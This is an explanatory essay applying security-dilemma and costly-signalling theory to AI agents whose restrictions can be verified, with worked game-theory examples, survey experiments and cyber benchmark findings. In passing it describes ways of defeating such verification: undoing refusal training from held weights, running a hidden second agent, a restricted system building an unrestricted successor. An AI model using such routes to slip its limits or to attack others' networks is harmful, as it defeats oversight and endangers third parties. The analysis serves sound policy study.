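# Verifiably defensive capability profiles for AI agents as a means of reassurance

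## What a defensive capability profile is and why one would show it

An AI agent is a program that uses a model, today usually a large language model, to choose and take actions through software tools with little human direction at each step. Its capability profile is the set of things it can do. A profile is defensive if it lets the agent protect its owner but gives it little power to harm anyone else. It is verifiable if an outsider can check those limits without relying on the owner's word. Most of the theory behind this idea comes from the study of arms races between states, so applying it to AI agents takes some care.

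Suppose two electricity companies, A and B, each run an AI agent that guards the company's network. Each agent reads logs, blocks intruders and does penetration testing, which means attacking its owner's machines as an intruder would to find weak points. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders better access to AI than attackers get, uses automated penetration testing as its example of a skill that helps both sides, since an owner can fix the weaknesses it finds and an attacker can exploit them. B's managers learn that A has bought an agent able to break into networks much like B's. They respond by expanding their own agent's powers, and perhaps let it probe A's systems for signs of a coming attack. A's engineers notice the probing, and both companies are now worse off, though neither wanted a conflict.

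To be reassured, B needs to know which actions A's agent can take and against whose machines, not just how such agents work in general. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), all the offensive systems it covered had some ability to execute actions on their own, but so did 85.7% of the defensive ones, so B learns very little from hearing that A's agent can act alone. The defensive agents mostly sorted alerts or ran predefined fixes, while the offensive agents more often chained steps into a complete attack.

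### The security dilemma

A and B are in a security dilemma, a situation in which the steps one party takes to protect itself make others less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes this dilemma among states, which have no authority above them to enforce agreements. States seldom have a means of protection like window bars, which make a householder safer without threatening the neighbours. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended.

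Jervis starts from the Stag Hunt, a game that goes back to Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag, and each of them likes that outcome best. Next comes chasing a rabbit while the others stay put, then everyone chasing rabbits, and worst of all is standing at one's post alone. Nobody gains by cheating a trustworthy partner, so cooperation fails only through doubt. How much doubt it takes depends on the payoffs. Call them *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, from best to worst. Staying at one's post pays when the chance that the partner also stays is above

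(*c* − *d*) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)).

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is 50%. Lowering the worst payoff to −7 raises it to 90%. This is why Jervis stresses how much a state loses if it is exploited: only a state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. Extending this from states to companies is an inference, but it suggests that a company with good offline backups can risk more trust in its neighbour's agent than a company that one intrusion would ruin.

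The Stag Hunt assumes that both sides only want to be left alone, but B cannot assume that about A. A security-seeking agent, developer or state wants to keep what it has and would not attack if it felt safe, whereas a greedy one would expand at others' expense even then. Glaser (1997) chose the word "greedy" in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* because the more common words, "expansionist" and "aggressive", can also describe a state that expands out of fear. In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992), Glaser had already complained that the standard models overlooked states that are both insecure and greedy. Calming such a state's fears removes only one of its reasons to attack.

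Mistaking one type for the other is dangerous. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) summarizes the usual advice for facing a greedy state, which is to deter it with more military strength and clear resolve. The same measures can further frighten a state that armed out of fear.

### Why a promise does not settle it

Reassurance means lowering a counterpart's belief that one is greedy. The counterpart is whoever has to decide whether to trust the restricted agent. The easiest way to attempt reassurance is to make a promise. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, meaning statements that require the speaker to give up nothing. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is greedy. A security-seeking A would promise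 not to attack, but so would a greedy A, since a calm neighbour makes an easier target. B should therefore still put the chance at 30% after hearing the promise.

Patell and Guest still see some value in assurances. Officials who stress the same goals over a long period reveal something about their priorities, and breaking a public pledge damages a state's reputation. They doubt that this damage would deter a state that stood to gain overwhelming power, partly because such a state would care less about what others could do to it. A costly signal, meaning an action that would hurt a greedy party more than a security-seeking one, is more informative. Scholars disagree about whether one is always available. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, a laboratory study of how benign parties build trust, describes "offensive realists", who hold that states must assume the worst about each other,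 and opponents who think that benign states can always find a signal costly enough to be credible but safe enough to send.

### Jervis's four worlds

Giving up the means of attack could be one such signal. Whether a security-seeking party can safely do this, and whether anyone would notice, depends on the two central variables in Jervis's article.

One factor is the balance between attack and defence. Attack has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. Jervis divides this into two questions. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attacking force. The second is whether, with the forces at hand, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow. Arms races are weaker when defence is cheap, and crises are dangerous when the side that strikes first has an advantage.

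The other variable is distinguishability, which is how well an outsider can tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones. It matters more for reassurance than the first variable does. Jervis judges that an advantage for the defence only eases the security dilemma, whereas a clear difference between defensive and offensive postures nearly abolishes it. Peaceful states can then recognise each other, and they get warning of an attack because an aggressor has to build offensive weapons before using them. They can also agree to ban weapons that serve mainly for attack.

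Crossing the two variables gives four worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell the postures apart** | World 1, "doubly dangerous". A security-seeking party needs the same arms as an aggressor and has reason to strike first. Nearest case: Europe before 1914. | World 2. The dilemma persists in a milder form. A security-seeking party can stay safe with modest forces, and others judge it by how much it arms. Nearest case: most of history. |
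| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | World 3. No dilemma, but aggression can succeed. A security-seeking party can arm differently from an aggressor, and must watch others closely. Jervis offers only a hypothetical case, with missile submarines that are easy to hunt. | World 4, "doubly stable". A security-seeking party has no reason to acquire offensive forces, and aggressors give themselves away by acquiring them. |

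Jervis thinks that World 4 would have existed in the first decade of the twentieth century if leaders had understood their own weapons. Trenches and machine guns strongly favoured the defender, but leaders believed that the attacker had the advantage. They also saw little difference between offensive and defensive postures, so they behaved as though they lived in World 1. The outcome depended on what leaders believed, which is why a profile should be verifiable. A limit on A's agent cannot reassure B if B cannot see it.

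Jervis did not discuss AI agents, but if the table is applied to them, a verifiable profile is an attempt to move from the upper row to the lower one. It does not change the column. If breaking into networks is much easier than protecting them, A's restraint makes it less safe, because its own agent can no longer strike at an attacker's machines. Nobody knows which column applies to advanced AI. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, compare AI systems capable of a takeover with similarly powerful aligned systems set to guard against them, and conclude that the balance remains uncertain.

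Visible defences alone prove little even in the lower row. Jervis remarks that criminals can wear bulletproof vests too, and that Hitler built a line of forts just as Maginot did. He cites Churchill's report that the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once the western fortifications stood, the countries of Central Europe would realise that France could not enter Germany, and would rethink their foreign policies. Strong defences at home can free a greedy state to attack elsewhere. The reassurance comes from a lack of offensive capability. But having that capability does not prove greed either, since a security-seeking state may find pure defence too expensive, need to retake lost ground, or have promised to attack on an ally's behalf.

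An early attempt to apply the grid to AI is Alex Ray's *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis’ Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Ray treats work on AI capabilities as offence and work on AI safety as defence, and asks whether an outsider can credibly see which of them an organisation favours. Outsiders may not be able to, because both kinds of work use very similar methods and experiments. If the analogy fits, Ray thinks, AI developers are in World 1. But Ray calls the comparison "lightly held" and the analogy weak. The post also concerns how developers invest rather than what a deployed agent can do, so it does not settle the case of A and B. A footnote may be more useful here than the grid. In it, Ray finds it hard to tell a convincing story in which real safety work brings a strategic advantage, because recruits, public support and partners may come to an organisation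 that merely looks safe. That gives a greedy developer a reason to work on looking safe.

### The four parts of a profile

What an agent can do depends on four things. Its model's skills are the tasks the model can perform, such as finding a flaw or writing code that exploits it. Its permissions and tools are the accounts, commands and programs it may use. Its reach is the set of machines, networks and people it can affect. Its computing resources determine how many copies can run, how fast and for how long. A's agent would normally need some of each to do B serious damage.

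Proposals for restricting agents act at different parts:

| Measure | Part of the profile | For company A's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scoped permission, a grant limited to named actions, resources and a period | Permissions and tools | It may patch A's own servers until Friday |
| Sandbox, an isolated environment | Reach | It runs where no connection to B exists |
| Design that works only on home ground | Mainly reach | It relies on sensors that only A's network has |
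| Removing a skill, or training the model to refuse | Model skills | It cannot, or will not, write an exploit |
| Hardware limit | Computing resources | Its chips cannot support thousands of copies |
| Defensive research priorities | Skills of future models | A's supplier spends on repairing flaws |
| Remote attestation, a signed hardware statement of which code is running | None: it is evidence about the other limits | B can check that the agreed software is running |

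Security engineers already use several of these measures for their own protection. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes sandboxes, containers and access tokens as ways to enforce least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. Using these measures to reassure a rival is harder, because the rival suspects the people who set the limits.

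The parts also interact. A single airtight limit might be enough, but an agent that may write and run code can build a tool that nobody gave it, and an agent with an email account can ask a person to do what its sandbox forbids. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) finds that protections for single components do not readily add up to guarantees about a whole system once several tools and agents interact. B would therefore be unwise to judge the whole profile by one well-made restriction. B may also learn nothing from some parts. If both companies rent the same model from the same developer, B already knows the model's skills and cannot infer intent from them, so only the permissions and the reach are informative.

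### Who is reassuring whom

Agents, developers and states can each try to reassure others, and each controls something different. The limits apply to the agent, but it can show at most its own capabilities, not those of other agents its owner might run. A developer trains the model and holds its weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, so it can change the agent's skills or deploy another version. A company like A, which only deploys the agent, controls its permissions and reach. States can buy from developers or compel them, and can regulate the data centres.

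A counterpart may not distinguish between these parties. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from Google DeepMind, which found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power. A developer could restrict its agents in good faith and still fail to reassure a foreign government that expects the US government to take over the technology. Conversely, a treaty between two governments would do little to reassure B if B is worried about what A's managers will do next month.

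### Three claims in one

"Our agent is purely defensive" can mean that the agent works under limits now, that it will keep working under them, or that its owner has no unrestricted agent elsewhere. People tend to take it to mean all three, but each claim needs its own evidence.

The claim about the present is the easiest to verify, since there is a particular system to inspect, but verifying it is still hard. Patell and Guest call the verification technology for highly capable systems relatively nascent, and inspection gets harder when the developer wants to keep its methods secret.

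The claim about the future depends partly on reversal time, meaning how long it takes to undo a restriction and regain the offensive capability. For some restrictions that time is short. Patell and Guest point out that anyone who holds a model's weights can easily undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests, so a developer would have to show that the model had not changed since the inspection. The owner can change as well. Jervis observed that decision makers cannot bind themselves or their successors, so a party that is sincerely security-seeking today may be greedy later, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. They also describe a power shift problem, in which a party's good behaviour while others can restrain it is weak evidence of how it would behave once they could not. AI adds a complication with no close counterpart in forts or fleets, because a restricted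 system may help to build its own successor, which need not have the same restriction.

The claim about what exists elsewhere asserts that something is absent, and inspecting the declared agent cannot establish that. For states, Patell and Guest think that checking it might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country to rule out secret data centres. The same problem arises on a smaller scale between A and B. If A were greedy, it could let B examine every permission and network rule of its guard agent, without faking any of them, and rent a second agent from a cloud provider the same afternoon.

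## When a restriction tells a security-seeking agent from a greedy one

Suppose B could inspect every limit on A's agent. B would still have to work out whether a greedy A would have accepted the same limits. A restriction tells the two types apart when showing it is worth the cost to a security-seeking agent and not to a greedy one. Let *R* be what an agent gains if its counterpart trusts it, and *k* what the restriction costs it. The condition is then:

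*k* < *R* for a security-seeking agent, and *k* > *R* for a greedy agent.

Suppose B's trust is worth 20 to either type of A, because B would stop probing A's network. To earn that trust, A must give up its agent's ability to break into outside machines. A security-seeking A loses only 5, because it used that ability occasionally to test equipment before buying it. A greedy A loses 30, because it meant to rob B. Accepting the restriction leaves a security-seeking A 15 better off and would leave a greedy A 10 worse off, so only a security-seeking A accepts. This is called a separating outcome because the two types act differently, which lets B tell which one it faces.

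Now suppose A can lift the restriction in secret. A greedy A then loses only 8, from the attacks it has to delay or hide, and gains 12 by accepting the restriction. Both types accept (a pooling outcome), so B learns nothing about which type A is. If B realises this, it will withhold its trust, and a security-seeking A will have given up 5 for nothing.

The original restriction worked because it took away something that only a greedy A wanted. Charging A for an audit would not separate the two types, because both would pay 15 and neither would pay 25. The example assumes that both types value trust equally, which is doubtful, since an unsuspecting neighbour is easier to rob. If trust were worth 40 to a greedy A, it would accept the restriction despite losing 30.

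B will rarely know these numbers, and some greedy agents will copy a restriction while others won't. Bayes' rule gives the belief B should hold in that case. Let *q* be B's prior probability that A is security-seeking, *s* the share of security-seeking agents that show the profile, and *g* the share of greedy agents that copy it. After seeing the profile, B should put the probability at

*qs* / (*qs* + (1 − *q*)*g*).

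Suppose B starts with a probability of 0.5 that the agent is security-seeking, and that all security-seeking agents show the profile. If 10% of greedy agents copy it, seeing the profile raises B's probability to 0.91. If 80% copy it, the probability rises only to 0.56, so B learns little from a restriction that may have been expensive to build.

A missing defensive profile suggests that an agent is greedy, but less strongly than it might seem, because a security-seeking agent can have honest reasons to keep offensive abilities. If the two types are equally common, and 60% of security-seeking agents and 10% of greedy agents show the profile, then an agent without it still has a 31% chance of being security-seeking.

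### Why Glaser and Kydd expect restraint to work

Glaser belongs to a group of scholars who think that states can often meet the separation condition. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* lists the signals they propose, which are cutting military spending, passing up an easy chance to expand, and investing mainly in defensive technology. Each of these limits a state's ability to attack, which matters more to a state that wants to attack. Glaser also rejects assuming the worst. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a state that cannot infer a rival's motives from the rival's weapons has received no new information, so it should not change its belief. Assuming the worst can lead it to adopt needlessly provocative policies.

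Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, turned the optimistic case into a formal theory. Its central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. Kydd developed the theory further in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. The model has two players and two rounds. Each player knows its own type but not its partner's, and in each round both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* sets out, the second-round payoffs are:

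| Player's type | Both cooperate | Defects against a cooperator | Both defect | Cooperates with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Greedy | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by a number α, so less is at stake in that round when α is small. Each player initially believes with probability *t* that its partner is security-seeking. The separation condition determines which values of α distinguish security-seeking players from greedy ones.

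A partner who trusts you in the second round is worth 2 whether you are security-seeking and cooperate with it or greedy and cheat it. Only a security-seeking partner will trust you, so the average value is 2*t*.

The cost of cooperating in the first round differs between the types. A greedy player always gives up α, because it would have earned α more by defecting, whatever its partner did. A security-seeking player gives up α if its partner turns out to be greedy, but gains α if the partner is security-seeking, so its average cost is α(1 − 2*t*). The types therefore separate when

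α(1 − 2*t*) < 2*t* < α.

With *t* at 0.3, any α between 0.6 and 1.5 satisfies this. If α is lower, too little is at stake in the first round, and greedy players sometimes cooperate to cheat in the second. If it is higher, security-seeking players are afraid to cooperate. A workable range exists at every level of trust above zero, so Kydd concludes that security-seeking states can always find a way to reassure each other, however suspicious they are at the start.

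The range gets very narrow as *t* falls, though. It runs from 0.2 to 0.25 when *t* is 0.1, and from 0.02 to about 0.0204 when *t* is 0.01. Real parties can't measure stakes that finely, so the theoretical guarantee may be of little use to deeply distrustful ones. Offensive realists have a related worry, which Evan Montgomery puts as the problem that a signal strong enough to convince others also leaves its sender exposed. His version depends on how well a defence can work without offensive means.

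The game suggests how A and B might begin, though applying it to them is an inference. A could first accept limits on its agent's access to a few of B's moderately valuable machines. The trial would be informative only if a greedy A would rather exploit those machines at once than wait. If B offers access only to something of little value, A's good behaviour proves very little.

### Four ways to pay for a signal

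In the reassurance game, a player signals by passing up a chance to exploit its partner. Other signals involve spending or risking something. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) starts from two kinds that the political scientist James Fearon described in 1997. In a sunk-cost signal, a state bears a cost immediately and cannot recover it. A state ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a penalty later if it breaks its word, as when a leader makes a public pledge and would lose face by abandoning it.

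Quek noticed that these differ both in when the signaler bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on later conduct. Combining the possibilities gives four kinds of signal. The examples for A's agent are inferences, since Quek writes about states that threaten war.

| Signal | When the cost falls | Depends on later conduct? | Possible version for A's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | A pays for an outside inspection |
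| Installment cost | Later | No | A commits to years of monitoring fees |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | A owes B compensation if the agent leaves A's network |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes | A pays a deposit and recovers it if the agent keeps to its limits |

Quek's example of an installment cost is the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's territory, which Quek estimates at roughly $260 million a year. Building the base is a sunk cost. With some installment costs, the sender may stop paying, so it needs another commitment to make its promise to pay believable. For instance, A could cancel its monitoring contract.

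Quek's example of a reducible cost is building bomb shelters. They cost money now but reduce a state's losses if it goes to war, so they make its threat to fight more credible. Patell and Guest reverse this for reassurance, so that a state recovers the cost by *not* attacking.

Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. Quek points out that mobilising troops costs money immediately and also puts a leader's reputation at risk if the troops then go home. Removing a skill from an AI model would combine the sunk cost of retraining with the continuing loss of whatever useful work the skill made possible. Whether the signal reassures depends on whether any of these costs is higher for a greedy agent than for a security-seeking one.

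### A state about to gain decisive superiority

Patell and Guest ask which of the four signals would work for a state that is about to gain a "decisive strategic advantage" through AI, which would let it get its way in every area of power indefinitely. They stress that such an advantage may never be possible. But a rival might fear it enough to attack early to prevent it, even at the risk of nuclear war, so the leading state has reason to reassure the rival.

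Their game has two players, the leader and the rival, and runs as follows:

1. Chance makes the leader security-seeking or greedy. The leader knows which it is, while the rival knows only the probability. The leader then picks a signal of size *m*.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack ends the game and costs each side *c*.
3. If the rival holds off, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploitation costs the rival *V_B*, which is more than *c*. It gives a greedy leader *V_D* and a security-seeking leader nothing.

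The leader's payoff depends on the kind of signal it chose. For a greedy leader the payoffs are:

| Signal | Rival attacks | Leader exploits its advantage | Leader holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | −*c* − *m* | *V_D* − *m* | −*m* |
| Installment cost | −*c* | *V_D* − *m* | −*m* |
| Tied hands | −*c* | *V_D* − *m* | 0 |
| Reducible cost | −*c* − *m* | *V_D* − *m* | 0 |

A security-seeking leader has the same payoffs with *V_D* set to zero.

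A sunk cost has no effect on what the leader does later, because the leader has lost *m* whether or not it exploits its advantage. It does not reveal the leader's type either. If *V_D* is 100 and *c* is 20, a security-seeking leader would pay at most 20 to avoid an attack, while a greedy leader would pay up to 120 because it also gets to exploit its advantage. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the greedy leader would also deter the security-seeking one. Patell and Guest prove that sunk costs never separate the types in this game, and installment costs fail for the same reason.

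Tied hands and reducible costs can do something different, because the leader pays *m* only if it exploits its advantage or, with a reducible cost, if the rival attacks. A greedy leader will hold back if the penalty is at least as large as the gain:

*V_D* ≤ *m*.

With *V_D* at 100, a penalty of 100 is enough, and both types then send the same signal and hold back. The rival learns nothing about which type it faces, so strictly speaking the leader has not reassured it, but the rival is safe because even a greedy leader would lose by attacking. This could also help with restricted agents, since B may not need to know what A wants if it can be sure that A would not profit from acting on it.

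Tied hands can separate the types only in an odd special case. Suppose a greedy leader suffers a loss *r* if it leaves its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that the rival will catch up. The types separate if *r* is at least *c* and the penalty is at least *V_D* + *c*, or 120 in the example. A greedy leader would then prefer an early war to a peace in which it had to restrain itself, so it would not send the signal. Reducible costs can also separate the types in this way, but sunk and installment costs still cannot.

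### How large the penalty must be

The condition *V_D* ≤ *m* is hard to meet, because the gains from decisive superiority could be enormous. This is how the model captures the power shift problem, in which good behaviour under constraint is little evidence of good behaviour without it. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a state's reputation would be a large enough penalty by itself. A dominant state can ignore other states, and its own voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if their country benefits. Patell and Guest do expect some penalty to remain, and they cite a survey experiment from which Takei (2025) concluded that such reputational penalties can make assurances credible.

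Financial penalties may stop deterring a country if powerful AI makes it vastly richer. A deposit that looks huge today could be trivial by the time the country decides whether to break its word. Larger collateral and automatic penalties might help, but they raise difficulties about who holds the assets and who detects violations.

The type shift problem adds a further condition. Let *p* be the probability that a security-seeking leader turns greedy after sending its signal but before gaining its advantage. If the rival does nothing, it expects to lose *pV_B*, and if it attacks it loses *c*. So it holds off only while

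*p* ≤ *c*/*V_B*.

Suppose *c* is 20 and *V_B* is 100, so the threshold is 20%. If the rival sees a 15% chance that the leader will turn greedy, it expects to lose 15 by waiting, so it waits. At 25%, it expects to lose 25 by waiting, so it attacks, even though it believes the leader is sincere today.

Patell and Guest use this formula to show how reassurance through tied hands can break down. But under their game's payoffs, a penalty of at least *V_D* would restrain a newly greedy leader as well as one who had always been greedy. The formula must therefore apply to leaders who have come to want dominance enough to accept the penalty. Patell and Guest suggest that such a change is possible, because a rival may expect a state's preferences to become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach.

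The same threshold applies to doubt about whether the leader is already greedy, when no penalty restrains the leader. In the earlier example, B's belief that A was security-seeking rose to 0.91 when few greedy agents copied the profile. A rival with that belief sees a 9% chance of greed and holds off, whereas a rival whose belief rose only to 0.56 sees a 44% chance and attacks. The risks of present and future greed can also combine to provoke an attack that neither would provoke alone. A 9% chance that the leader is already greedy and a 15% chance that it will turn greedy if it isn't give a total of about 23%, which is above the threshold.

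This all assumes the leader is certain to gain decisive superiority, which Patell and Guest call the most challenging setting. A real rival might doubt that such superiority is possible or that the leader will achieve it. It might also expect to catch up later, in which case the restraint only has to last until then. Suppose the rival puts the chance of decisive superiority at 40% and the chance that the leader is greedy at 44%. If these are independent, the chance of disaster is about 18%, below the threshold. Even a signal that most greedy leaders would copy might then be enough to dissuade a worried rival from attacking. This extension of the formula is an inference, but it fits Patell and Guest's view that restraint is easier to demonstrate under realistic uncertainty.

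### Removing the option to attack

The four signals make it less worthwhile for a leader to exploit its advantage, but they don't prevent it from doing so. Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees," actions that make exploitation very difficult or impossible. An AI system might lack the capabilities needed for exploitation, or it might reliably refuse to use them.

A verifiably defensive capability profile is an attempt at a foreclosure guarantee, which rules out an attack no matter how much A could gain from it. The guarantee holds only if A's agent cannot break into B's network and A can neither quickly restore that ability nor use another agent. Such a guarantee is much stronger than a promise backed by a sacrifice. But if A can restore the ability or switch agents, the restriction only makes an attack harder, and a greedy A will weigh the effort and expense of getting around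 it against what it could steal.

Besides verification, Patell and Guest see a difficulty with inventions that have both peaceful and military uses. An AI system with no skill at attacking might still help its owner design technology that could be used in an attack. Preventing this would mean restricting research as well as weapons, and the owner would lose many harmless discoveries. The broader restriction therefore raises *k* in the separation condition for the security-seeking agent too. If *k* becomes high enough, even security-seeking agents will refuse the restriction.

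### Why the two models disagree

Kydd's game leaves room for reassurance at any level of trust, while Patell and Guest's game almost rules out separation. The difference comes from their assumptions:

| Assumption | Kydd's reassurance game | Patell and Guest's game |
|---|---|---|
| When a greedy party can exploit the other | In both rounds | Only after it gains superiority |
| What the signal costs | A chance to exploit the other now | A payment or a possible penalty |
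| Value of the other side's trust | The same for both types | Much greater for a greedy leader |
| How the other side protects itself | It stops cooperating | It starts a war |

The first assumption is probably the most important. A greedy player in Kydd's game reveals itself because it can't resist a valuable opportunity in the first round. Patell and Guest's leader has no such opportunity until it is already dominant, so it can wait. Patell and Guest add that once the leader has decisive superiority, conflict would carry almost no risk for it, which is another reason to wait.

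The reassurance game would give a similar answer under the same assumption. Decisive superiority makes the second round vastly more valuable than the first, so α is tiny. With *t* at 0.3, separation fails when α is below 0.6. The models therefore differ less in how signalling works than in whether anything available today could tempt a greedy party to show itself. Kydd's optimism is justified only if the parties can choose an early test with stakes reasonably close to the later ones.

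Whether a signal can separate the two types also depends on how much each gains from being trusted. In Kydd's game both types gain 2 from a trusting partner, so a signal only has to lower the greedy type's payoff more than the security-seeking type's to separate them. But in the example with *V_D* at 100 and *c* at 20, the rival's patience is worth 20 to a security-seeking leader and 120 to a greedy one. A signal would have to lower the greedy leader's payoff by at least 100 more than the security-seeking leader's to cancel out that difference.

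The game that better fits AI agents depends on who is reassuring whom. Two companies that deal with each other for years, and can each disconnect without losing much, are more like Kydd's players, while a developer or state that expects a sudden and lasting lead is more like Patell and Guest's leader. Even between companies, one successful intrusion could be valuable enough that a greedy agent would behave well for a long time before attempting it.

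### What people do with these signals

In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Brandon Yoder and Kyle Haynes used Kydd's game in an experiment to test whether people send and interpret signals as the theory predicts. They recruited 321 people, almost all undergraduates at Purdue University, and collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions.

In each game, a computer paired the players at random and gave each the payoffs of a security-seeking or a greedy type. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was security-seeking, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first-round multiplier α ranged from 0.2 to 2. In the second round, a security-seeking player earned $1 if both players cooperated and nothing if they cooperated but their partner defected. Between the rounds, players guessed their partner's type, earning 50 cents for a correct guess, and stated how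 confident they were.

The basic mechanism worked. Cooperation became better evidence of good intentions as it became riskier, and players rightly trusted it more. Security-seeking players made less than 60% of the cooperative moves when α was 0.2, but nearly 85% when α was 2. Pairs of security-seeking players also did best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd's theory predicts.

They cooperated much less often than the theory predicts, though. The experimenters had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, and in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, every pair of security-seeking players should have cooperated in the second round. Across all levels of trust combined, the cooperation rate peaked at just over 40%, at an α of 0.6. With high initial trust, it peaked at 54%. With low initial trust, between 60% and 80% of these pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. Yoder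 and Haynes see this as evidence against Kydd's claim that initial distrust need not prevent reassurance.

Some of the failures came from excessive pessimism. In the first round, 43.4% of security-seeking players defected when a rational one would have cooperated. With high trust and α at 0.6, defecting earned an average of $0.65, while cooperating earned $0.91. The defectors also learned less from a partner's cooperation. Their trust rose by 0.19, compared with 0.25 among players who had cooperated, and they guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time rather than 79%. A similarly pessimistic counterpart might remain suspicious of a restriction that ought to convince it.

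Yoder and Haynes caution that policymakers may reason better than their subjects did, which could make the results too pessimistic. The results could also be too optimistic, because the game was simpler than a real negotiation. The players knew the exact payoffs and could see for certain whether their partner had cooperated, and B would have neither advantage when judging A's agent.

Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They read about a country that threatened war over a disputed territory and had attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to its threat, on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. Each person saw only one kind of signal at one cost. They then rated the chance that the country would carry out its threat, from 0 for very unlikely to 6 for very likely. The average ratings were:

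| Signal | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Low-cost signals were no more convincing than free ones, except when the costs were reducible. If the same holds for reassurance, a token restriction might earn A no more trust than a promise, but even a small refundable deposit could help. The evidence for installment costs was weak, since the difference between a cost of 0 and a cost of 10 could easily have been due to chance.

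But Quek's respondents judged threats, and a sunk cost may work better for a threat than for a promise of restraint. A state that pays heavily to threaten war may well be more willing to fight, while a greedy state in Patell and Guest's game has good reason to pay for false reassurance. If people carry their intuitions about threats over to promises of restraint, an expensive but uninformative gesture could mislead them. B should therefore focus more on what a greedy A would have lost by making the gesture than on how much A spent.

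Political leaders also react to costly threats. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament and found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how leaders and the public judged a country's resolve. Reassurance may be harder to convey than resolve. Kim (2021), in *Quick on the Draw*, studies negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good, in how Americans perceive costly signals. A counterpart with this bias could give one suspicious login by A's agent more weight than months of work within its limits.

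## Whether offensive and defensive AI capabilities can be told apart

A restriction separates greedy agents from security-seeking ones only if it takes away something that attackers need and defenders don't. For companies A and B, that was the ability to break into outside machines. Whether A's agent could give up this ability and still guard A's network depends on how much of a defender's skill is also an attacker's skill. Cyber security is the best place to look, because researchers have measured AI agents at both attacking and defending.

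### A defender's work, task by task

Guarding a network involves roughly five tasks. *Asymmetry by Design* sets a list of offensive cyber capabilities beside a parallel list of defensive ones and finds that they overlap heavily, but some tasks overlap much more than others. An approximate division looks like this:

| Task | Skill an attacker also needs | Skill mainly for defence | Reach the defender needs |
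|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Knowing what normal activity and intrusions look like | Sorting large numbers of alerts | Read access to its own logs |
| Finding a flaw | Nearly all of it | Covering the whole system | Its own code and machines |
| Proving that the flaw matters | Writing a working exploit | Ranking flaws by urgency | A test copy of the system |
| Writing a patch | Understanding the flaw | Removing every instance without breaking the program | Its own code |
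| Deploying the patch | Very little | Scheduling the change and keeping services running | Permission to change its own machines |

Monitoring a network for intruders is largely separate work from attacking one. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report on detecting offensive cyber agents, recommend AI systems that filter and rank security alerts, and honeypots, which are decoy machines that attract intruders. Both can operate without accessing machines outside the defender's network. An attacker has no alerts to sort, though knowing how these tools work helps an attacker avoid them.

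Attackers and defenders need nearly the same skill to find flaws. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) tested agents on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. The best agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, earned only 57 of the 120 points for finding flaws. Earlier experiments with the same benchmark suggest that finding flaws is the hardest part, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 90.2% on repair when it was told which mechanism was broken. An agent good enough to defend these contracts therefore already has the scarce skill that an attacker needs. An attacker also needs less of that skill. Claude Opus 4.6 found at least one flaw in 30 of the 40 tasks, which might be enough for an attacker, but a defender would still have to worry about all the flaws it missed.

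Proving that a flaw matters means showing that someone could use it to do harm. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests this step separately, with 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn that input into a working exploit. A defender can sometimes skip this step and fix every flaw that causes a crash. But a company with thousands of reported flaws and few engineers will want to know which ones an attacker could use.

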